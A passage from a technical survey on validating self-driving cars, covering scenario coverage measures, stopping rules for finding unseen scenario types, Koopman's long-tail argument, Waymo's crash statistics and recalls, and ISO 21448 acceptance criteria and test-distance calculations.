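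- complexity of the interactions
- how well the user can control the scenario
- diversity of regional traffic rules

GAIA-1, which generates driving videos, and Text2Scenario, which turns written descriptions into simulator scripts, both score 71%. They have the same rating in every dimension, although their outputs are so different that a developer could hardly swap one for the other.

An average also lets high ratings make up for a serious gap. A tool with the lowest rating for vulnerable road users and full marks for everything else would score 85%. The weights also affect the ranking. The survey scores two tools, Genesis and SEAL, at 44% and 40%. If the complexity of interactions counted double, SEAL would lead by 48% to 43%. One of the six dimensions, user control, is a feature of the tool rather than a road condition, while weather and light have no dimension of their own.

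Zhou and colleagues state that the weights are assumptions that haven't been empirically validated, and that the score doesn't predict how safely a car will drive. The score rates what a tool has been shown to generate, so a developer who uses a tool that scores 71% could still test a far smaller share of the domain.

### When nobody knows the total

The measures so far divide by a list that somebody wrote. Another approach estimates the total from recordings. The SUNRISE review describes a method by Glasmacher and colleagues that represents each recorded scenario as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, in a space with one dimension per parameter. The covered volume is everything inside at least one ellipsoid. As recordings accumulate, this volume grows more slowly, and the researchers fit a Weibull curve to the growth:

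V(n) = V_total × (1 − e^(−(n/λ)ᵏ))

Here *n* is the number of scenarios, and λ and *k* set the speed and shape of the growth. Coverage is the volume so far divided by V_total. It meets the demand for a percentage, but it would reach 100% only with infinite data.

The total is an extrapolation, so it can be far off. Suppose the covered volume is 60 units after 1,000 scenarios and 75 after 2,000. With *k* = 1, the total is 80 and coverage is 94%. With *k* = 0.5, the curve fits the same two measurements, but the total is about 120 and coverage is 62%. More measurements would help determine *k*, but the total would still depend on how the curve continues beyond the data.

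Some researchers check whether new recordings still add anything, rather than estimating a total. They may count the distinct sequences of manoeuvres, or measure how much the estimated distributions change as data are added. When the results level off, the data are called *saturated*. Neither measure is a percentage, so it is hard to say when the data are sufficient.

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, observed clear saturation in inD, a set of 13,499 recorded paths of road users at four German junctions. They assigned 59,253 basic scenarios to the recordings, covering every second. But they say that four junctions are far from complete for any reasonable domain. The saturation curve levelled off because the recordings contained little more that was new about those four junctions, and adding a fifth with a tram line could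 make it rise again.

How the types are defined also matters. A list that divides road users into "vehicles" and "everything else" is complete but not useful, because anything that could appear fits into it. Glasmacher and colleagues therefore require each type to have a positive description, so that an unfamiliar object stays unassigned and somebody notices it. They also recommend regular rechecks, since new kinds of road user can appear after the data have saturated.

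### The coupon-collector stopping rule

*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) proposes a statistical rule for when to stop looking for new types of scenario. The rule uses the *coupon collector's problem*, which is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to get every picture in a series. For example, seeing all six faces of a fair die takes 14.7 rolls on average.

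Scenario types are not equally common, and nobody knows how many there are. The researchers therefore add one hypothetical unseen type and choose its probability, *p*. They scale down the probabilities of the known types to make room for it, then simulate random draws until every type has appeared. They repeat this many times to find the number of samples, *S*, that is enough to include every type in, say, 99% of the simulations. If the developer has recorded more than *S* scenarios and none is of a new type, the search can stop.

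In one of their examples, a motorway has 45 known types, and *S* is 46,561 for *p* = 1 in 10,000 and 99% confidence. A developer with 50,000 recorded scenarios could stop searching. For *p* = 1 in 100,000, *S* rises to 512,982, so the same developer would have to keep searching. The number of known types makes little difference if they are all much more common than the hypothetical one. *S* then follows from the formula for failure-free driving in the first section, with "no new type" in place of "no failure". At 99% confidence it is close to −ln(0.01)/*p*, or 46,052 in the first case.

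The researchers conclude that, with a probability of 99%, no unseen type this common exists. Strictly, the calculation shows that if such a type existed, the developer would have had a 99% chance of seeing it. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the rule to groups of scenarios found by software. It states that a large enough dataset contains, at the chosen confidence level, all the categories more common than *p*.

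#### What the rule assumes

The answer depends largely on *p*, which Hauer and colleagues admit is hard to choose in advance. The recordings in the second section had about 25 cut-ins and slowing vehicles per hour. At that rate, a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios occurs once every 400 hours, or two or three times a day for that section's fleet of 1,000 cars. Rarer types can also add up, since a hundred unseen types at 1 in 100,000 each together make up 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Estimating that total requires other methods.

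The rule also assumes that the samples are independent and come from the domain in question. Scenarios from one trip share the same road, weather and time of day, so 50,000 scenarios from a single week provide much less evidence than the formula implies. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal the scenario types that occur in mountains.

A coverage percentage also depends on what counts as a type. A van that cuts in and a van that cuts in and then brakes hard could be one type or two. If software groups the recordings, the way it measures similarity determines how many types there are. Broader groups make full coverage easier to reach because there are fewer types to cover.

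Hauer and colleagues start by asking whether the list of scenario types is complete and whether each type has had enough tests with specific values. They leave the second question open. Even a developer who has recorded every type of cut-in may have tested the car at only one gap.

### Between the tested points

Coverage is good evidence of which combinations of conditions haven't been tested. If no test had a cyclist on a roundabout at night, that combination is marked as uncovered, and the developer can add a test or explain why none is needed. The SUNRISE review notes that a low percentage may also come from counting combinations that don't occur, such as rain inside a tunnel.

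A ticked box is weaker evidence, even if the car passed. Suppose a car passes cut-in tests at gaps of 5, 10, 15 metres and so on up to 60, but a fault makes it brake late at gaps between 21 and 24 metres. Coverage of the five bands is 100% and the car passes every test, yet the fault affects about 5% of cut-ins if gaps are spread evenly. Passing at 20 and 25 metres would rule out the fault only if the car's behaviour changed smoothly with the gap, and the autopilot tests by Li and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

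Alexander and colleagues expected that coverage would at least be an efficient guide to finding faults, but the early experiments give little support for this. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* reports planting faults in a simple simulated car and comparing tests guided by coverage with random ones. Coverage had only a very slight advantage. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, repeated the comparison at a road junction in varied conditions and found no advantage.

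Both experiments tested particular versions of the method on simulated cars, so they aren't conclusive. One possible reason for the result is that random tests also fill boxes. If each run lands in one of 60 equally likely boxes, filling them all takes about 280 runs on average, which is few enough to run easily in simulation. Guidance should help more if random tests are very unlikely to fill some of the boxes.

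Alexander and colleagues themselves advise against relying on coverage alone. They consider it most useful as a check on tests that engineers chose for other reasons, because tests that software generates solely to increase coverage tend not to challenge the car.

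## Estimating the risk from situations no test contained

The coupon-collector rule limits how common any one unseen type of scenario can be, but thousands of rarer types, which engineers call the *long tail*, may still add up to a large risk. If these types cause most of a car's failures, fixing faults one at a time barely makes the car safer, even after a billion miles of testing.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

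In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop presentation, Carnegie Mellon University safety researcher Philip Koopman (2018) illustrates the problem with two examples. In each example, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average. One car's surprises are spread evenly over 100 kinds and the other's over 100,000. Each car drives a billion test miles and meets about 1,000 surprises, and its engineers fix every kind they have seen.

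If a kind of surprise should appear m times on average, the chance that it never appears is e^(−m). That gives the following results:

| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average sightings of each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Kinds seen at least once | Almost certainly all | About 995 |
| Miles per surprise before fixing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles per surprise after fixing | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

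The engineers have fixed nearly all the faults in the car with 100 kinds of surprise. The other car has improved by 1%, although its engineers have fixed almost ten times as many.

More driving would help very slowly. The car would need to drive about 69 billion miles to meet half of the 100,000 kinds, and the RAND study's fleet of 100 cars would take more than 3,000 years to drive that far. Simulators and test tracks are faster, but Koopman points out that they only test situations somebody has thought of. The example also assumes, in the developer's favor, that every fix works, no fix causes a new fault and the roads never change.

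Most real systems probably have both common and rare faults. Suppose half of a car's surprises come from 50 common kinds and the other half from 50,000 rare ones. The first billion miles of testing and fixing would double the distance between surprises to about 2 million miles, but the second billion would increase it by only about 1%. Koopman calls this limit the "heavy tail testing ceiling". A developer who had seen only the first billion miles would have little reason to expect this slowdown.

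### Estimating the unseen share

You can tell which of Koopman's two cars has the long tail by counting how often each kind of surprise repeats. The failure rate doesn't show this, because both cars fail equally often before any fixes. In 1,000 surprises, the car with 100 kinds meets each kind about ten times. For the car with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 are of a kind it meets only once.

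The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses this difference:

share of future surprises that will be of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all surprises seen

For the car with 100,000 kinds, the estimate is 990/1,000, or 99%. For the car with 100 kinds, usually no kind appears only once, so the estimate is zero.

This works because we can remove each surprise from the record in turn and check whether another of the same kind remains. If none does, that surprise would have been new to engineers who had seen only the others. This is true of exactly the kinds seen once, so their share of the record estimates how often the next surprise will be new.

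Multiplying the unseen share by the surprise rate gives the risk that would remain if every fix worked. For the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise, that is 0.99 surprises per million miles, or one every 1.01 million miles. This matches Koopman's figure, but the tester can calculate it without knowing how many kinds there are.

Some risk can remain even when the estimate is zero. Suppose that the last 300 of the 1,000 surprises included no new kind. By the formula for failure-free driving, the developer can be 95% confident that kinds missing from the first 700 make up less than 1% of surprises. Such surprises would then occur at most about once per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death over the same distance, so whether this limit is low enough depends on how often such a surprise would kill someone.

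### How the estimate goes wrong

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that conditions stay the same. A new city, a new season or a software update can introduce kinds of surprise that could not have occurred before. The robotaxi company Waymo described an example in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus classified themselves as blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing. The features were older, but the failure appeared only with the new release, so no record of earlier surprises could have included it.

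The surprises also have to be independent. If each surprise for the car with 100,000 kinds affected three cars in the fleet on the same afternoon, no kind would appear only once, and the estimate would fall from 99% to zero, although the tail would be as long as before. Similar clusters occur in practice. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). If several of them met the same closure, a tester should count those as one surprise.

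The estimate also depends on how engineers sort surprises into kinds. It is 100% if they describe each surprise in so much detail that no two match, and zero if they file them all under "misjudged the road ahead". A reasonable rule is to count two surprises as the same kind if one fix would cure both, but applying it takes some investigation. A month before the Bay Area incidents, Waymo cars in Phoenix had driven past signs closing a ramp. Both groups of cars ended up in construction zones, but teaching a car to recognise ramp signs might not help it with cones.

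Finally, testers have to count failures before anyone fixes the faults. If engineers fixed each of the 100 kinds the first time it appeared, no kind would appear twice, and the estimate would be 100% even though the car was almost free of faults. To avoid this, testers can keep one version of the software unchanged, replay later encounters on it, and count every one it fails.

Even a correct estimate doesn't account for how much harm a surprise causes. A kind of surprise that scratches a bumper counts as much as one that kills a pedestrian. The developer can make a separate estimate for serious surprises, but will have far fewer of them to count.

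### Koopman's case for remote assistants

By 2026 Koopman was considering edge cases as well as how many miles a developer should test. His *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent or leave out, however common it is on the road. His team once found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained on scenes in rain or near construction zones, where such clothing is normal.

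An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. For example, a pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a construction worker may hold up a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop in both cases. It can pass the fixed sign once the way is clear, but it has to wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns the sign around.

The definition rightly emphasizes the car's experience. But, as Koopman accepts, it also makes every mistake an edge case unless some equipment was defective, so no incident could count against the definition. It fits the August 2025 school-bus fault awkwardly, because Waymo's filing attributes that fault to a change in prediction software, not to a shortage of school buses in the training data.

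Koopman argues that more training data won't solve the problem, because there are, for practical purposes, infinitely many edge cases, and retraining on a known one may not work. He suspects that retraining is harder in *end-to-end* systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions, because it is difficult to work out which data would change a bad behavior. Developers only need to catch enough edge cases to make the residual risk acceptable, but Koopman thinks even that is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

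In the meantime, companies rely on *remote assistants*, people who answer a car's questions when it is unsure. Koopman argues that robotaxis are currently not viable for general use without them, except under highly constrained conditions, and that the assistants are therefore essential to safety. He sets four conditions for this to work:

- The car has to know when to ask for help.
- The assistant has to understand the situation, including what happened before the request.
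- The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
- The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, because the car often can't correct them.

The first condition limits what even perfect assistants can achieve. Suppose that the car with 100,000 kinds of surprise asks for help in 90% of them, and that assistants resolve 95% of those requests in time. This prevents 85.5% of the failures and raises the distance between them from about 1 million miles to about 7 million. With perfect assistants, the distance would be about 10 million miles. Koopman considers the problem of knowing when to ask far from solved, because learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

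Requests may also arrive all at once. If a power cut switched off the traffic lights and a tenth of a fleet of 4,500 cars needed help, the company would suddenly have 450 requests to answer. Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how the fourth condition can fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Because the car did request help, the incident is evidence about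 the reliability of remote assistants, not about the car's ability to detect surprises.

### Replies to the long-tail argument

Koopman's arithmetic assumes that fixing one kind of surprise does nothing for the others. Developers of learned systems expect training on some situations to help with others. In February 2026 Tech Brew, a technology news site, quoted Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, who agrees that trying to collect every edge case "doesn't work very well" but points out that a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons can handle situations she has never seen, because she can reason about them. He argues that a car with some understanding of how people behave would need far less data than one that learns by memorising. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, sees this kind of reasoning as an advantage of end-to-end systems,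 which Koopman suspects are harder to repair.

The disagreement comes down to one quantity. Suppose that training on the 995 kinds of surprise seen in testing also cures a share g of the unseen ones. The distance between surprises is then

1.01 million miles / (1 − g)

That is about 2 million miles if g is 50%, and about 100 million if g is 99%. A developer could estimate g by training the car on surprises from the first half of a test campaign, then checking in simulation how many of the new kinds of surprise from the second half it handles. A high g is harder to achieve because so little of the data is informative, a problem Liu and Feng describe as the curse of rarity. The robotaxi company Motional says that less than 1% of the driving data its fleet collects is helpful, according to Tech Brew.

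#### Slowing down when unsure

A car may be able to handle a surprise safely without working out what is happening, because it can slow down or stop if it detects something odd. Koopman accepts much of this, and his 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* argues that cars will need a way to detect surprises. He also describes slowing down when he saw a person at the roadside and a dog standing on its hind legs in the middle of the road. The dog was straining against a leash that he couldn't see, and he would have caught the leash if he had driven between the dog and the person.

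But a car can notice a hazard and still do the wrong thing. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, which reduces their exposure to floods but doesn't make them better at handling one.

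A more cautious car would also stop more often for no reason. If it meets one real surprise per million miles and stops needlessly once per 1,000 miles, it makes 1,000 needless stops for each useful one. Some of those stops cause problems. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites at least 55 reports of robotaxis interfering with emergency responders in San Francisco, a number that later rose to 74. Some of the robotaxis had stopped to avoid a crash and were blocking the way. None of the incidents definitively harmed anyone, but delaying an ambulance or fire engine creates a risk that a count of robotaxi crashes leaves out.

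#### Counting total harm

Perhaps the best reply is that passengers and pedestrians care about how often people get hurt, not how many kinds of unexpected situations cause the injuries. Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen. If a robotaxi fails in strange ways but injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, its long tail of rare failures may be acceptable. This reply can be tested against data, most of which come from Waymo.

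### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
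| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo had about 180 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and the benchmark predicted 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48%. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

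The Waymo figures come from reports that companies must file with federal regulators. The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most, because human crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be about 74%.

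An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a large reduction. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police and found 68% fewer of them than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warned that the federal crash data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report their mileage.

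Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too few freeway miles to compare. It can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. It also combines every software version since the service began, so a new fault in the latest release could take a long time to affect the average.

#### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a separate comparison of deaths. Even with no deaths, 271 million miles would fall just short of the RAND study's 275 million. The RAND figure uses the national death rate, which is a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and country roads.

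The category of serious injuries and deaths is more informative. Waymo had about three such crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Allowing for chance at 95% confidence, the true average could be as high as nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%. But most of the expected crashes in this category involve serious injuries rather than deaths, so a higher death rate could go unnoticed.

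Waymo also points to a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but they provide little information about fatal mistakes that only an automated car would make.

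#### How the record bears on the long tail

The record is strong evidence for the reply about total harm, at least on city streets. Waymo's injury rate includes crashes from unlisted situations that occurred during those 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars had met an unsafe surprise every million miles, as in Koopman's example, and every surprise had injured someone, surprises alone would have caused more injury crashes than Waymo has had in total. So either such surprises are rarer than that, or most of them don't hurt anyone.

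Waymo goes further and argues that its cars' low crash rate shows they can handle many challenging situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, because they now meet such situations regularly. This inference is fair for situations that occur often but much weaker for very rare and very severe ones. Suppose a failure occurs once per billion miles and kills ten people each time. That failure alone would cause about as many deaths per mile as human drivers do, yet a fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without encountering it.

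A low average can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen argue that being safer than human drivers overall isn't enough, because a new technology may shift risk from one group to another. For example, eleven of the 74 San Francisco incidents were in or around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

### School buses and closed freeways

Waymo's difficulties with school buses make it less certain that a developer can at least fix the faults it has found, which the long-tail argument assumes. The company installed a fix for the August fault between 5 and 17 November 2025, after 12 citations and no collisions, and filed a recall in December.

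Austin's school district complained in a letter to Waymo that five violations had happened after the company told it on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The update didn't reach the whole fleet until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old software. But Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents and that they continued after the December recall.

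*NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that the federal regulator opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents the regulator identified occurred after the update was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The inquiry has not reached a conclusion, and a count of incidents alone doesn't show whether the cars became worse at stopping or met more buses.

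Whether human drivers do better is also disputed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman counts two failed fixes and estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that Waymo's record of school-bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Waymo says its record was better than human drivers' from the start. Koopman's estimate concerns traffic violations, so it could be correct even though Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes.

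In Koopman's original example, if one fix in ten fails, the car with 100 kinds of surprise still meets a surprise about every 10 million miles, instead of every 22 billion. A developer with a short list of faults can then be almost as badly off as one with a long tail of rare faults.

#### The freeway incidents

The freeway incidents also followed an attempted fix. After cars entered construction zones in April and May 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving and updated its software to recognise the zones better and give them priority over other hazards. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June.

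*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In a separate incident, a car appeared to try to get around police holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways until it shows that it has corrected the problem. The department called Waymo's driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then paused freeway service nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

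Later that month Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled them to. At the end of November, one of the recalls still had no final remedy. For now, Waymo is dealing with closed freeway lanes by keeping its cars off freeways, which narrows the operational design domain much as its interim remedy for floods did.

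None of this contradicts the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because that comparison leaves out freeways and ends in June. The 11 incidents in closed lanes also caused no collisions or injuries, which supports the view that many surprises do no harm. But with only 11 incidents, if they were independent, the chance of a collision in each could be as high as 24% and there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no collisions. Koopman argues that "getting lucky doesn't scale", so a potentially severe event remains a safety problem even if nobody was hurt.

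The recalls are weak evidence about the length of the tail. They look more like a short list of recurring faults than 100,000 different surprises, because school buses, road works, floods and police officers directing traffic are all familiar, and several of these failures happened repeatedly. But regulators usually act on patterns, as Koopman and Widen note, so a failure that happened only once would seldom lead to a recall. The Good-Turing estimate depends on the number of one-off failures, so anyone who wants to apply it to Waymo would need the company's full record of surprises.

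## Deciding whether the evidence justifies putting a vehicle on the road

Before launch, a developer compares the estimated risk with an acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 lists several grounds for accepting a risk instead of setting one criterion for everybody, and the same car can pass on one ground and fail on another.

### Choosing a criterion

The standard's list includes four principles:

- *Positive risk balance*: the system prevents more harm than it causes.
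- *As low as reasonably practicable*: the developer keeps reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- *At least as good as existing systems*: the risk is no higher than that of a comparable system already in use.
- *Minimal endogenous mortality*: the added risk of death is small compared with the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

Betschinske and colleagues point out that each of these needs a benchmark. A positive risk balance requires an estimate of the harm prevented, while "reasonably practicable" requires a study of what further safety measures would cost.

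Suppose a new robotaxi would have one injury crash per million miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison is 3.77, so the robotaxi would easily achieve a positive risk balance. Waymo's own rate is 0.67, so the robotaxi would be less safe than the existing system if the regulator counts Waymo as that system. If a cheap extra sensor would halve the robotaxi's crashes, the developer hasn't made the risk as low as reasonably practicable, however the robotaxi compares with human drivers and Waymo.

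### From a criterion to a test distance

An annex to ISO 21448 gives an example about automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver doesn't react to an obstacle. The hazard is unintended braking, in which the system detects an obstacle that isn't there and brakes hard, and the vehicle behind hits the car. In the example, the risk is acceptable if unintended braking is no more frequent than rear-end collisions caused by human drivers.

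The developer divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, that gives one collision per 3 million kilometres. To be cautious, the developer uses the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, and can add a safety factor. A factor of 2 lowers the acceptable rate of unintended braking to one event per 6 million kilometres.

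This benchmark is too strict because most unintended braking doesn't end in a collision. It is also too lenient because emergency braking can't prevent every rear-end collision, so a system that caused as many as human drivers do would cause more of them than it prevented.

The acceptable rate then has to become a *validation target*, something a test can pass or fail. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A car exactly at the acceptable rate would have λ failures on average over the test distance, and the chance of it having *k* or fewer is

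Σ e^(−λ) λⁱ / i!, for i from 0 to k

The developer chooses the distance that makes this chance 5%. For zero failures, this is the bound from the first section, with λ equal to 3.0. The test can also allow a failure or two if it is longer:

| Failures allowed | λ | Test distance | Chance that a car twice as good passes | Chance that a car ten times as good passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 18 million km | 22% | 74% |
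| 1 | 4.7 | 28 million km | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 38 million km | 39% | 97% |

The zero-failure test is the shortest, but a car twice as good as required would fail it almost four times out of five. A developer who expects the car to be only slightly better than the criterion should therefore plan for a longer test.

The developer has to fix the test plan before testing starts. A developer might plan to drive 18 million kilometres without a failure, have one, and extend the test to 28 million. A car exactly at the acceptable failure rate would then have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, and a second extension to 38 million would raise it to 9.4%. *Sequential tests* let the developer check the results continuously without raising this chance. However, Betschinske and colleagues found that a published sequential test for driver assistance set one of its two reference rates worse than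 the acceptable one, so it no longer limited the chance of passing an unacceptable system.

ISO 21448 requires a safety factor of at least 1 but doesn't specify a confidence level. In this example, 63% confidence requires 6 million kilometres, 95% requires 18 million and 99% requires about 28 million. Anyone reading that a car "met its validation target" therefore needs to know the confidence level as well as the distance.

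### Ways to shorten the road test

The most effective way to shorten the test is to allow for the fact that only some unintended braking leads to harm. If another vehicle is close behind in 10% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in 10% of those, one unintended braking in 100 causes a collision. The acceptable rate of unintended braking then rises to one per 60,000 kilometres, and the test shrinks from 18 million kilometres to 180,000. But if both shares are really 20%, one in 25 causes a collision, and the shorter test allows four times the acceptable risk.

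Betschinske and colleagues' conclusion that no alternative could fully replace road testing comes from examining ten approaches, including this one, sequential testing and simply accepting less certainty. The other seven are:

| Approach | How it saves driving | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count precursors | Measures frequent events, such as false collision warnings inside the software | Data from an earlier system may not apply to the new one |
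| Use redundancy | Tests each sensor separately | The sensors may fail together |
| Bayesian statistics | Adds knowledge from earlier vehicles | There is no accepted way to turn that knowledge into numbers |
| High-yield routes | Sends test cars where failures are likely | Nobody has shown how to correct the result on real roads |
| Extreme value analysis | Extrapolates from near misses to crashes | The answer depends on how near misses are measured |
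| Replayed recordings | Runs new software on old sensor data | New sensors may need new recordings |
| Scenario tests | Stages rare events | There is no accepted threshold for sufficient coverage |

They rated the approaches using their own judgement and do not claim that the ratings are objective. They think precursors and extreme values are especially worth researching because engineers can also use both to learn how the system behaves before it fails.

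Bayesian statistics can shorten a test without adding any knowledge, through the choice of *prior*, a description of which failure rates seem plausible before testing. A flat prior treats all rates alike and requires the same 18 million kilometres as before. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires only about 11.5 million, more than a third less. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until researchers agree on how to include earlier evidence.

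### When the model may be wrong

All these distances are valid only if the statistical model is right. A developer who relies on weighted scenario tests also depends on the exposure model, and the error bars don't include errors in that model.

Imagine that the weighted tests give one failure per 10 million kilometres, but there is a 5% chance that the exposure model is badly wrong and the true rate is 100 times higher. Relative to the estimate, the expected rate is

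0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95

or about one failure per 1.7 million kilometres. Most of the expected failures come from the unlikely case in which the model is wrong. Another million simulations would not change this because they would use the same exposure model.

A fairly short road test could reveal that the estimated failure rate is far too low. If the true rate were 100 times the estimate, the car would fail about once per 100,000 kilometres and have only a 5% chance of driving 300,000 kilometres without a failure. Completing that distance without a failure would lower the probability of such a large error from an initial 5% to about 0.3%, and the expected failure rate from six times the estimate to about 1.3 times. Confirming the original estimate by driving alone would take 30 million kilometres.

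The short test is unlikely to catch smaller errors in the estimated failure rate. A car that fails five times as often as estimated would still have an 86% chance of passing.

### From a passed test suite to a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a car judged by scenarios, the argument has to connect "the car passed the weighted suite" with "the car is safe in operation". The step between them requires several further claims, each with its own evidence:

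| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The scenarios cover the operating domain | Traffic recordings, coverage measures | The list omits a kind of situation |
| The weights match real exposure | Data from the same roads | The car's own driving changes what it meets |
| The test results apply to the real car | Comparisons of simulation, track and road | The simulated camera sees objects that the real one misses |
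| Unlisted situations add little risk | Road driving, estimates of the unseen share | There is a long tail of rare failures |
| The released car is the one tested | Version records, reviews of changes | A late update alters its behaviour |

If a safety case depends on five independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being false, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of them is false. The case as a whole can therefore be weaker than any single claim in it. Dividing the case into claims does help a reviewer find the weak one, which a single pass rate can't do.

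The SUNRISE project built its safety assurance framework around this kind of argument. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* describes a sequence of steps: creating scenarios, allocating them to test platforms, running the tests, evaluating them, making a decision, and monitoring in service. Each type of scenario score supports at least one of these steps.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass mark for driving. Waymo's published release criteria combine several kinds of evidence, including collision-avoidance tests and predicted collision risk, rather than relying on one score.

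*A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology* (O'Malley, 2023) proposes a single score for a car's performance across all its test scenarios. In that scheme, the score supports only one of three "legs" of the safety case. The other two are sound design methods and the company's safety management and culture.

O'Malley also warns that a developer who knows the test scenarios in advance can prepare a car for them, so that it scores well without being as safe as the score implies. To prevent this, O'Malley proposes two sets of scenarios. One is the same for all cars with the same domain and abilities, which allows comparison, and the other is partly random, so the developer can't anticipate it. O'Malley left a trial on a physical vehicle to future work.

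#### Kodiak's risk assessment

Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, says it estimates risk for its safety case using the same three factors as the risk sum (Smith, *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns*). It compares the result with collision rates for human drivers in similar conditions.

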